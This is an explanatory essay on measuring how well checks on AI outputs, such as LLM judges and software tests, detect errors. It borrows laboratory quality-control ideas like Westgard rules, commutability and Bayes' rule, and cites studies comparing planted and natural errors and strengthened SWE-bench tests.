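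*The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) calculates how well several rules detect this shift with two controls. Rule 1-3s catches it 45% of the time, and adding 2-2s raises this to 59%. A rule that rejects a run if the average of the two readings is more than 1.47 SD from the mean catches it 89% of the time and rejects 3.8% of good runs. Averaging works better because random variations in the two readings partly cancel out, while a shift affects both.

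Both Westgard and Giannoli and colleagues recommend the usual targets of at least 90% detection and no more than 5% false rejection. A more precise analyser makes these easy to meet. If 8 units were 6 SD, the largest tolerable shift would be 4.35 SD, and rule 1-3s would catch it 99% of the time. In *Westgard Sigma Rules*, Westgard and Westgard (2014) recommend only that rule for such an analyser, but four rules, preferably with four controls, when the tolerable error is only 4 SD. When the tolerable error was below 4 SD, Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues had no start-of-day rule that reached 90% detection, and they concluded that the measurement needed improving. An organisation whose AI system makes many subtle errors may likewise gain more from a better system than from another check.

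The targets are conventions, and the right balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. In an invented case from *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules*, 1% of runs have a serious shift, and catching one does 50 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Good runs are 99 times as common as bad ones, so tightening the limits is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false rejection brings at least 99/50, or about two, extra percentage points of detection.

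### Types and grades of defect

The size of a false claim can't be measured in SDs. So for text and code, the nearest equivalent to a power function is a table of detection rates by type of defect, such as a wrong number or a missing study, and by severity within each type. The hospital could plant errors of one type, overstated benefit, at three levels of severity. In the mildest, a briefing says that a dressing cut infections by 12% when the study found 10%. In the next, it says that the dressing prevents infections when the study found only an association. In the worst, it recommends a dressing that the study found harmful.

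The equivalent of the largest tolerable error is the mildest grade of error that would change the committee's decision. The committee can require 90% detection from that grade upwards. Catching 20 out of 20 planted errors is not enough to show that a judge meets this target, because a judge with a true detection rate of 90% would do so about one time in eight, and a somewhat worse judge could too. It takes at least 29 out of 29 to make the result unlikely (below 5%) for any judge under 90%.

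*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) includes a table of this kind for AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six judges saw the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the system's responses. A rule-based program also checked the same copies, looking at things like doses and required laboratory tests.

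| Planted error | Copies | Caught by a majority of judges | Caught by the rule-based program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 90% | 100% |
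| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| **All errors** | **416** | **87%** | **71%** |

The overall figures leave out most of what a user would want to know. The benchmark's own grader had an even better total, 91%, but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test. Ghafouri also graded each error by the harm it could do, using fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed. Five judges caught all 12 errors of the highest grade. The sixth, a medically tuned model called MedGemma, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. Twelve errors are too few to show much about dangerous errors in general, but the four missed overdoses are a good reason not to rely on MedGemma to check doses.

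In text, a more dangerous error can be harder to detect, unlike in a laboratory, where a larger shift is both more dangerous and easier to detect. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and found that a model caught 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of reversed meanings, although a reversed meaning is far more likely to mislead a reader. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a similar pattern for false figures. Checks caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages, many of which had become implausible, but only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts. A 12.8% change to a large company's accounts looks normal to anyone without the true figure. The hospital can't assume that a judge which catches mild errors will also catch serious ones, so it has to plant both kinds.

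One way to get closer to a real power curve is to vary the amount of damage. *BabelJudge* (2026) has a severity setting that controls, for example, what fraction of an answer's closing sentences to delete. This measures sensitivity to the amount of text lost, which may not match the seriousness of the error, because the last sentence of a briefing could be its most important warning or just a courtesy.

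Detection rates also depend on the conditions of the test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research manuscripts and asked two models for peer reviews. The reviews caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told the models to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, one model caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and the other 28%, but neither caught any reversed trends. Both models are well behind current ones, so the differences between error types are more informative than the detection rates themselves. The model that Parekh and colleagues tested found 50% of the errors when it read documents one at a time and 2.8% when it read them in large batches, where it also reported errors that no document contained. A hospital that tests its judge on single briefings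 should therefore give it one briefing at a time in actual use.

### What carries over from the laboratory

A serious objection to borrowing these methods is that AI errors don't meet their assumptions. Laboratories can calculate a detection rate because their errors vary along one scale, the readings follow a bell curve, and the analyser behaves the same way from day to day. AI defects come in separate kinds, so the detection rate for a reversed result can't be calculated from the rate for a wrong date. The system producing them also changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deployed model's outputs as a process that depends on earlier outputs and adapts to its users, and argues for continual monitoring.

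Laboratories have the same difficulty when their own assumptions fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology*, applied Westgard rules to five tests for hepatitis, syphilis and HIV and found a median false-rejection rate of 43%. That figure is partly due to a lenient definition, which counted a rejection as false whenever the control still came out correctly as positive or negative. But new batches of reagent also contributed, as 22 of 88 batch changes moved the average reading by more than 3 SD. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the mean after each new batch and used different rules for positive and negative controls, the median fell to 15%, compared with 26% for the Westgard rules over the same months. The 15% rate was still three times the usual target.

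Given this objection, the hospital can't calculate detection rates from theory or guess the rate for one type of defect from the rate for another. It can still count the two rates directly and choose a check by the mildest defect that matters. It has to repeat the counts whenever the model, the prompt or the subject of the briefings changes. Relying on the counts also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which needs separate evidence.

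The hospital can use the control chart to monitor the judge. Suppose the judge normally catches 60% of planted errors, and staff plant 100 new ones of the same types each month. The number caught will vary by chance around 60, with an SD of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. A count of 45 or fewer is more than 3 SD below normal, and somebody should find out what changed.

### What a pass is worth

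The committee mostly wants to know how likely an approved briefing is to be false. This can't be calculated from the detection rate alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are defective, and a check rejects 60% of the defective outputs and 5% of the sound ones. It passes 40 defective outputs and 855 sound ones, so 40 of the 895 passed outputs (4.5%) are defective. If the check rejected only 20% of the defective outputs, 80 of the 935 passed outputs (8.6%) would be defective, which is little better than the 10% before checking.

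This calculation is an instance of *Bayes' rule*, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in. If *p* is the share of outputs that are defective before the check, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then

share of passed outputs that are defective = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator counts the defective outputs that pass, and the denominator counts all outputs that pass. When *d* equals *f*, the result is *p*, as happened with the hospital's eight items. Ghafouri's judges came close to this when they saw only the agent's final answer. They rejected 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty runs in which the error hadn't changed the final answer. Someone who looked only at those faulty runs would have concluded that the judges caught over half the errors.

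The result also depends heavily on *p*. Suppose a check catches 60% of defective outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 1% of outputs were defective before the check, 0.4% of those that pass are defective. If 30% were defective, 15% of those that pass are. A vendor therefore can't tell a hospital how likely a passed briefing is to be wrong without knowing how often the hospital's briefings are wrong before the check.

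Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable when defects are rare. Ghafouri calculated that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real fault if 1% of runs were faulty, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. If reviewers at the hospital complain that most warnings are false, the judge may still be good, and making it less strict would let through more of the few real errors.

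A check also misses some kinds of error more than others. Eighteen of the planted errors that could cause temporary harm or worse got past a majority of Ghafouri's judges, and all 18 were misreported values. Someone who reads outputs after such a check should therefore look up the reported values first. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe", and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. A clearer instruction about what counts as a failure might be an easy fix for part of this weakness.

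### Combining checks

Westgard compares using several control rules to running two liver tests and diagnosing a problem if either is positive. This raises both detection and false rejection. Rejecting only when a second test confirms the first lowers both. The table shows three checks that each catch 60% of defects and falsely reject 5% of sound outputs, assuming the checks make mistakes independently.

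| Reject the output when | Defects missed | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| any check rejects it | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| at least two reject it | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| all three reject it | 78.4% | 0.01% |

The first row comes from multiplying the chances that each check passes an output, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 for a defective output and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 for a sound one. False rejections accumulate quickly. Eight independent items that each wrongly reject 5% of sound briefings would together reject about a third of them.

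The last row describes the common bad habit of rerunning an unreliable judge, up to three times, until it passes the output. This rejects only outputs that fail all three runs. Gruber and colleagues warn laboratories about a version of this habit, because a control that fails once will quite probably fall within the limits on a second try even if something is wrong.

Using three checks helps much more when their misses are independent. If all three miss the same defects, together they still miss 40%, as one check would. Suppose again that 10% of outputs are defective. After one check, 4.5% of the outputs that pass are defective, and after three checks with independent misses, 0.8% are. If the three checks miss the same defects but reject different sound outputs, the figure is 4.9%, which is worse than with one check, because the second and third checks remove only sound outputs.

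The Westgard rules overlap a good deal. *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020) simulated a million readings of one control for each size of shift. Rule 1-3s detected a 2 SD shift 15.8% of the time. Adding 2-2s raised this to 24.0%, and adding 4-1s as well raised it to 28.9%. Adding 10x and R-4s to those three raised it only to 29.1%. The false-rejection rate was 0.27% for 1-3s alone and 0.63% for all five rules.

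R-4s needs readings on opposite sides of the mean, but a shift pushes them all to the same side. Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs of Multirules* presents it as a rule for random error, which it does help detect. Rule 10x needs ten readings, and by then a large shift has usually broken another rule. It raised detection of a 1 SD shift from 6.0% to 7.7%, but a shift that small may not matter to any patient. Walker and colleagues point out that alarms about harmless shifts waste as much effort as false alarms, although the usual false-rejection rate doesn't count them. The same is true when a judge rejects briefings over real but trivial flaws.

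AI judges also tend to miss the same errors. Ghafouri's six judges caught 84% of the planted errors on average. If their misses had been independent, at least four of the six would have caught about 94%, but the actual majority caught 87%. For misreported values, voting lowered the catch rate from 49% for the average judge to 35% for the majority, because a correct warning is outvoted whenever most judges miss the error.

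Pairing the majority of judges with the rule-based program raised detection to 97%. This is about what we would expect if the two methods missed errors independently, since they would then both miss 29% of 13%, or just under 4%. The program missed all 60 wrong codes, which the judges caught, but it caught twice as many misreported values as the judges did. The study can't show how often the program rejects sound work, because Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed the program. A hospital that adds such a program to its judge would have to measure that rate on briefings an expert has confirmed are correct.

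## Whether planted errors behave like real ones

The hospital's detection rates all come from planted errors. Real errors are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label, which is why *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) used planted ones to test how well models detect false statements. But a detection rate measured on planted errors holds in real use only if the check catches real errors about as often.

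Suppose the judge catches 90% of planted false claims but only 60% of real ones. If, as before, 10% of briefings are false and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, the committee will expect 1.2% of the approved briefings to be false, when the true figure is 4.5%.

### Commutability

Medical laboratories have the same problem with their control samples. Suppliers pool specimens from several patients, spike them with the substance to be measured, and stabilise or freeze-dry the mixture, as Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*. An analyser may react to the additives and give a different reading for the control than for a patient's blood containing the same amount of the substance.

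A control is *commutable* if it behaves as patient samples do. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) give the formal definition in *Commutability study on three CRMs*. Commutability is how closely the relation between two measurement procedures' results for the control matches the relation between their results for other specified materials, usually patient samples. For example, if procedure B reads 10% higher than procedure A on patients' blood, it should also read about 10% higher on the control. Linsinger and colleagues stress that commutability depends on the pair of procedures as well as the control, so a control that is commutable for A and B may not be commutable for A and C.

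*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, a study of vitamin D tests, shows how laboratories test whether a control behaves like a patient sample. The researchers measured 50 patient samples by a routine procedure and a reference procedure, then fitted a line to the paired results. They drew a 95% prediction interval around the line, the band in which a new patient sample should fall 95% of the time. A control passes if its pair of results lies inside the band.

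For example, suppose patient samples that read 100 on procedure A nearly always read between 105 and 115 on procedure B. A control that reads 100 on A passes if it reads 112 on B and fails if it reads 96, although neither 100 nor 96 looks odd by itself. The method is weak when the difference between the two procedures varies erratically across patient samples, because the band is then so wide that almost any control passes. The vitamin D study avoided this by also applying a limit fixed in advance.

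Controls often fail such tests. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point-of-care glucose testing* tested three kinds of control on five bedside glucose meters. Controls made from human whole blood were commutable on three or four of the five meters, depending on the sample. Commercial controls and pooled serum were either non-commutable or gave inconclusive results on all five.

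*Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (Miller and colleagues, 2011) looked for the same fault in laboratories' records. When a laboratory starts a new batch of reagent, staff can measure both controls and patient samples with the old batch and the new one. If the control is commutable, its result should change by as much as the patients' results do. Miller and colleagues had 1,483 such comparisons, covering 82 substances and 661 changes of batch. In 40.9% of them, the change in the control differed significantly from the change in the patient samples, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce.

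In 83.1% of the comparisons, the control moved by less than 1 SD, which staff would normally take to mean that nothing had changed. Yet in 37.7% of these cases, the change in patients' results was significantly different from the change in the control. The same was true in 57.0% of the cases where the control moved by 1 SD or more, so an apparent shift was often misleading too. Some of these differences were probably too small to affect any patient, since a statistical test can detect trivial ones. Even so, Miller and colleagues concluded that laboratories could not rely on controls to verify that patients' results stay consistent when the reagent changes.

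### When patients' results shift

Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage hearing and the kidneys, so hospitals monitor its level in patients' blood. In May 2016 Roche recalled its gentamicin reagents in Australia because they made results 15% to 20% too high. Koerbin, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*, reconstructed how one laboratory missed the error. Before the recall, the laboratory's controls never broke the 1-3s, 2-2s or 4-1s rules. They set off ten alarms under another rule, but staff treated that rule only as a warning, and further testing looked normal each time.

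The laboratory also took part in an external scheme, which sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. The laboratory's results looked good because the scheme compared them with those of other users of the same faulty reagents. Roche users as a group clearly differed from users of other methods, but Koerbin and colleagues think that laboratories attributed the difference to non-commutable samples, so knowing that controls are imperfect gave them a reason to ignore a real problem.

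Koerbin and colleagues then calculated a moving average of 100 patient results. It crossed its control limit on 20 March 2016, two months before the recall. But it did not detect a second error, a wrong correction factor that made results 20% too low from October 2016. Gentamicin levels vary so much between patients that the limits were 40% either side of the mean. With limits that wide, the March alarm was probably partly due to chance. During the second error, the controls did fall below their lower limits repeatedly, but the laboratory was still using limits adapted from another manufacturer's test and decided only to keep watching.

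A larger incident began in England in 2024. Some analysers made by Trinity Biotech were giving results that were too high on the HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar and is used to diagnose diabetes. According to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*, 16 hospital trusts used the machines and at least 55,000 people needed another blood test. Not all of these people had been misdiagnosed. The clearest figures on wrong results come from Luton and Dunstable Hospital, which invited more than 11,000 patients back and retested about three quarters of them. The Patient Focussed Laboratory Medicine Group reports in Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026) that 45% of the repeat results differed from the originals by more than the permitted tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to a milder category for 21% of patients, and from the milder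 category to normal for another 21%.

The calibrators, samples of known value that set an analyser's scale, were part of the cause. Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, reports that the manufacturer retested its unexpired calibrator lots and all of them met its release criteria. But the values it had assigned to recent lots were towards the top of the permitted range, and those for earlier lots were towards the bottom. Replacing an old lot with a new one could therefore raise every patient's result, although both lots had passed. The manufacturer also named carryover from one blood sample to the next and analysers in poor condition as causes.

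Some laboratories' quality controls and some external schemes showed the bias from as early as April 2024, but reports to the regulator described it as intermittent. Patient data showed it too. Freeman describes a spike in new diagnoses of diabetes and pre-diabetes around July and August 2024 where laboratories used Trinity machines, but not where they used a competitor's. The BBC reports that diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected. Very few laboratories were calculating averages of patients' results, which the Patient Focussed Laboratory Medicine Group thinks would have revealed the bias months earlier. The group includes a clinical lead of the NHS programme that reviewed the incident.

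The hospital committee can watch its real briefings in a similar way. Suppose the share of briefings that recommend adopting a treatment rises from 30% to 45% after the supplier updates the AI system, while the judge still catches its usual number of planted errors. The rise may have a harmless cause, such as a different set of topics, but it is still a good reason to have an expert read some of the new recommendations, because the planted errors may no longer resemble the system's real mistakes.

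### Mutation testing

Software engineers plant errors in a program to find out whether its tests are any good. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault into each, and runs the tests on every copy. Each copy is called a *mutant*, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

Suppose an online shop gives a discount if the total is at least 100. A mutant gives the discount only if the total is more than 100. Tests with totals of 50 and 150 pass on both versions, so they miss the mutant. Because the mutant survives, the programmer knows to add a test with a total of exactly 100, which catches it.

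Real faults can be much more complicated than planted ones. The method therefore depends on what DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, called the *coupling effect*, which means that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective in uncovering much more complex ones. It also depends on the programmer being competent and understanding the task, so that a wrong program is "close" to a right one, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assumed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. An AI system's wrong output may not be close to a right one. For example, no small edit will correct a briefing that rests on a trial that never took place.

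Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the coupling effect in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the tests with and without the new test that exposed it. If mutants are a fair substitute for the fault, the new test should also detect some mutants that the other tests miss.

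This happened for 73% of the faults. Just and colleagues inspected the other 95 by hand. For 32 of them, a better tool could have produced suitable mutants, for instance by swapping two inputs to a function. For the remaining 63, they knew of no obvious kind of small change that would work.

Some of the 73% has a simpler explanation, because a new test may run code that no earlier test ran. The mutation score rose in 94% of the cases where that happened, but in only 59% of the cases where the new test ran no new code. The sample of real faults was also selective. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept only faults that they could isolate and that an existing test could reproduce, so the sample leaves out faults that no test had exposed.

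Test suites with higher mutation scores also tended to detect more real faults, and this correlation was stronger than the one between detecting real faults and the amount of code tested. That supports using mutants to choose between two test suites, but it doesn't show that a suite which catches 80% of mutants will catch 80% of real faults. A suite can also catch a smaller share of planted faults than of real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

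One way to measure how closely a mutant resembles a real fault is to see whether they make the same tests fail. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the *Ochiai coefficient* for this:

tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real fault)

If the real fault makes nine tests fail, the mutant makes four fail, and three tests fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√36 = 0.5. It is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both. The measure compares the faults only by their effects on the tests, not by what they look like, and those effects are what matter for a detection rate.

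### Planted and natural errors compared

Two studies from 2026 directly compare planted and natural errors for AI reviewers. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 language models reviewed code that describes digital circuits. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug from an AI code generator, and a version with one small planted change. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Both detection rates are above the usual 90% target, but a team that used the planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs the models would miss would expect only about a third of the actual number.

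Mahmud suggests that a planted change is often a single visible symbol, while an AI-written bug is part of code generated to look right. The models rejected correct code at nearly the same rate in both cases (22% and 21%), as they should, because the correct versions were the same. The designs were short, at most 134 lines. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, made about half of all the misses on Mahmud's full set of 114 designs, but it does not explain the whole difference, since ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones.

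A much larger gap appears in *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could mark the wrong words in long image descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions, and human annotators marked and corrected its errors. Another model then planted new errors in the corrected texts. The table shows the share of wrong words that Gemini 3 Pro found when it checked the descriptions.

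| Type of error | Planted | Natural |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text shown in the image | 88% | 40% |
| Colour | 72% | 10% |
| Position | 63% | 9% |
| Number | 55% | 12% |
| **All errors** | **66%** | **10%** |

The gap exists within each type, so a different mixture of types can't explain it. Gemini checking its own work can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.4 found 61% of the planted words and 9% of the natural ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the planted errors harder to find by discarding those that GPT-5.2 could spot without seeing the image. This lowered GPT-5.2's detection rate on planted errors from 75% to 53%, still far above its 8% rate on natural errors.

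The models still ranked similarly on both kinds of error, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. A hospital could therefore use planted errors to see which of two judges is better, even if they show little about how good either is. The comparison may be less reliable when two judges are close, because the models in this test ranged from nearly useless to fairly good, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

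*HalluPeer* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It trained a detector entirely on planted errors in reviews of scientific papers, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had identified 20 real errors. The detector found all 20. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, but flagging reviews at random at that rate would have found only four or five of the errors, so training on planted errors clearly helped it detect real ones. Still, 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%, and the annotators may have missed the subtlest errors.

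Planted errors that look realistic may still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 AI-written programs for students' work and rated the AI-written errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But the AI-written errors were mostly clean, textbook mistakes, while many of the students' errors fitted no category. Planted errors may also behave differently from real ones even when their types match. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted arithmetic errors that closely matched the models' own, yet training on them did not teach the models to correct their own mistakes. That experiment concerned training, so it is only indirect evidence about detection.

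### Making realistic planted errors

The hospital can make its planted errors more like real ones and then test whether the judge treats them alike.

1. Experts read a random sample of briefings against the cited studies and record each false main claim. The sample has to include briefings that the judge passed. If the hospital collected only defects that the judge had rejected, the judge would appear to catch 100% of them. When one briefing in ten is false, finding 50 real defects takes about 500 readings, and this is the expensive part of the procedure.

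2. The experts note the type of each defect, how far the claim departs from the study, and what a reader would have to look up to notice. A published list of common errors is a poor substitute. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared the errors in AI-written code for an artificial benchmark and for real projects. On the benchmark, 72% were failures of a test's expected result, but on the real projects only 5% to 18% were.

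3. An editor plants errors of the same types, in the same proportions, in briefings that an expert has confirmed are sound. These should include omissions, which made up all seven of the planted errors that no AI system caught in Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The editor also has to carry each error through the whole briefing. If the summary says that a dressing prevents infections but a later paragraph still says that it made no difference, the judge can find the contradiction without opening the study.

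4. A second expert confirms that each altered briefing contains the intended error and no other. Some planted faults turn out to be harmless. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 mutants that tests had failed to catch and found that nine weren't faults at all. Real cases need the same scrutiny. Mahmud discovered that six supposed bugs were quirks of the simulator, and these six had accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

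5. The hospital shuffles the planted and real cases and runs the judge on all of them. It counts a defect as caught only if the judge names it. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs in Mahmud's study but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

An intermediate option for step 3 is to use errors that a model makes under deliberately arranged conditions, which Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish from both natural and artificially constructed errors. For instance, the hospital could give its AI system only the abstract of a study and keep the briefings in which the system overstates the result. The system then writes both the error and the surrounding text, though errors it makes without the full study may differ from those it makes with it.

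Suppose the judge catches 45 of 50 planted errors and 30 of 50 real ones. The difference between the detection rates is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.08, or 8 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 46 points (about two standard errors either side), so the planted errors are clearly easier for this judge. The hospital should use the 60% rate to calculate how much evidence a pass provides. It should also look for the error types where the two rates are closest, because planted errors of those types may still be usable.

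Even if the judge caught 40 of 50 errors in both groups, the true rates could still be 16 points apart. The hospital would need about 125 cases of each sort to be reasonably sure that the rates were within 10 points of each other, even if the two results were identical. The hospital also can't include real errors that its experts overlook, and the judge may well overlook those too.

The two measurement procedures in the definition of commutability correspond here to the expert and the judge. The judge should catch planted and real errors equally often when experts consider them equally serious. Commutability depends on the pair of procedures, so the hospital has to repeat this comparison when the judge or the AI system changes, just as it has to remeasure detection rates.

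Laboratories have a cheaper way to keep checking whether processed controls behave like real samples. Vierbaum and colleagues added a few unprocessed samples to the processed controls that an external scheme was already sending to laboratories for three hormone tests. The processed controls were suitable for most combinations of hormone and manufacturer. For two combinations, they did not behave enough like the unprocessed samples (insufficient commutability), and four were inconclusive because there were so few samples.

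The hospital could likewise make 20 of its 100 monthly test cases real defects, drawn from the experts' latest readings. After six months it would have 120 real cases, enough for a fair estimate of the judge's detection rate if neither the judge nor the AI system had changed. The 80 planted errors each month would show more quickly whether the judge had worsened since the previous month.

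## Tests that accept wrong code and reject right code

The hospital needs an expert to find out whether a briefing is false, so evaluating its checks is slow. Checks on code are easier to study because tests are programs. Anyone can read exactly what a test requires and rerun it on thousands of outputs. AI-written code therefore offers unusually good evidence of how often a widely trusted check accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects right ones.

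A single test can both accept wrong code and reject right code. Suppose someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of names, and the test requires it to turn "Ann, Ann, Bob" into "Ann, Bob". A function that removes only adjacent duplicates passes, although it would leave "Ann, Bob, Ann" unchanged. The test also rejects a function that returns "Bob, Ann", even though the request didn't specify an order. In Messick's terms, the test leaves out part of the construct and is also affected by something irrelevant to it.

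Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other, and a careless fix makes the test worse. If the programmer makes the test ignore order by comparing only which names occur, it no longer checks for duplicates, so it also accepts "Ann, Ann, Bob".

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark of real software problems. Each task comes from a resolved *issue* (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the project's tests, which the model is not given, succeed on the changed code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should succeed after a proper fix. The others already succeed on the old code and should still succeed if the patch has not broken the features they cover.

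OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to improve SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each issue. Their author wanted to confirm that one particular fix worked, so the tests may use a function name that only this fix introduced, and they may miss mistakes that its author was never going to make. This was usually good enough for the developers because other people also read and discussed the code before accepting it, but SWE-bench uses the tests without that review.

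Before adding a task, builders of coding-task collections confirm that its tests fail on the old code and pass on the original fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this doesn't show that the tests accept every correct fix or reject every wrong one. The check runs the tests on only two of the programs a model might write.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that SWE-bench also leaves out many of the developers' tests, because it runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran all of each project's tests on patches from three AI tools, 7.8% of the patches that had passed broke something. Even the full set of tests misses errors, because the developers did not write it with AI patches in mind.

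### Wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring AI agents at the end of 2025. Their method has two stages, and GPT-5 does most of the writing.

In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the official fix and the official tests, and writes more tests. It then rereads its new tests and loosens any that depend on details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model adds tests to execute any of those lines that the new tests miss.

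The second stage borrows from mutation testing. The model writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the tests, such as one that accepts "NO" and "no" when it should accept any mixture of capitals. A majority of three model verdicts determines whether each patch is treated as behaving differently from the official fix. The model then writes tests to catch the wrong patches that pass, and loosens any test that fails a patch that behaves correctly. The whole procedure cost about $2.50 per task.

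One task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that it passed the database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 failed a new test that used passwords that weren't text.

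The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The 30 agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of them changed rank. An organisation that picked an agent by its original rank might have picked a different one using the new scores.

These figures assume that a patch which fails the new tests is wrong, but people could disagree about that in the Django example. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer might reasonably reply that anyone who sets one should put it in quotation marks. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, with smaller groups for errors such as wrong types. But they had no category for patches that were right after all, so their review is weaker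 evidence that the patches were wrong than a blind review would be.

An earlier attempt to strengthen the tests found much less. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 tasks with insufficient tests in two versions of SWE-bench, and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, so it missed a patch that crashed when only one input had gaps. Some of the other wrong patches passed because the program that reads the test logs treated comments as test names. UTBoost's tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 patches in the later study, so a low count of wrong patches may just mean that the search was not thorough.

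### Code coverage as a proxy

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its *coverage*, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. Coverage is easy to measure, and low coverage is a good reason to distrust the tests, since they can't detect a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is much less informative, because a test may run a line without checking what it does.

With the Django patches, the original test covered the line that put the unconverted password into the environment variable, but it missed the fault because it used only one type of password.

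Yu, Cao and colleagues measured how much coverage contributed to their results. They counted the tasks where the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before.

| New tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---:|---:|
| First set of model-written tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests added for unexecuted lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests added against wrong patches as well | 251 | 14.6 points |

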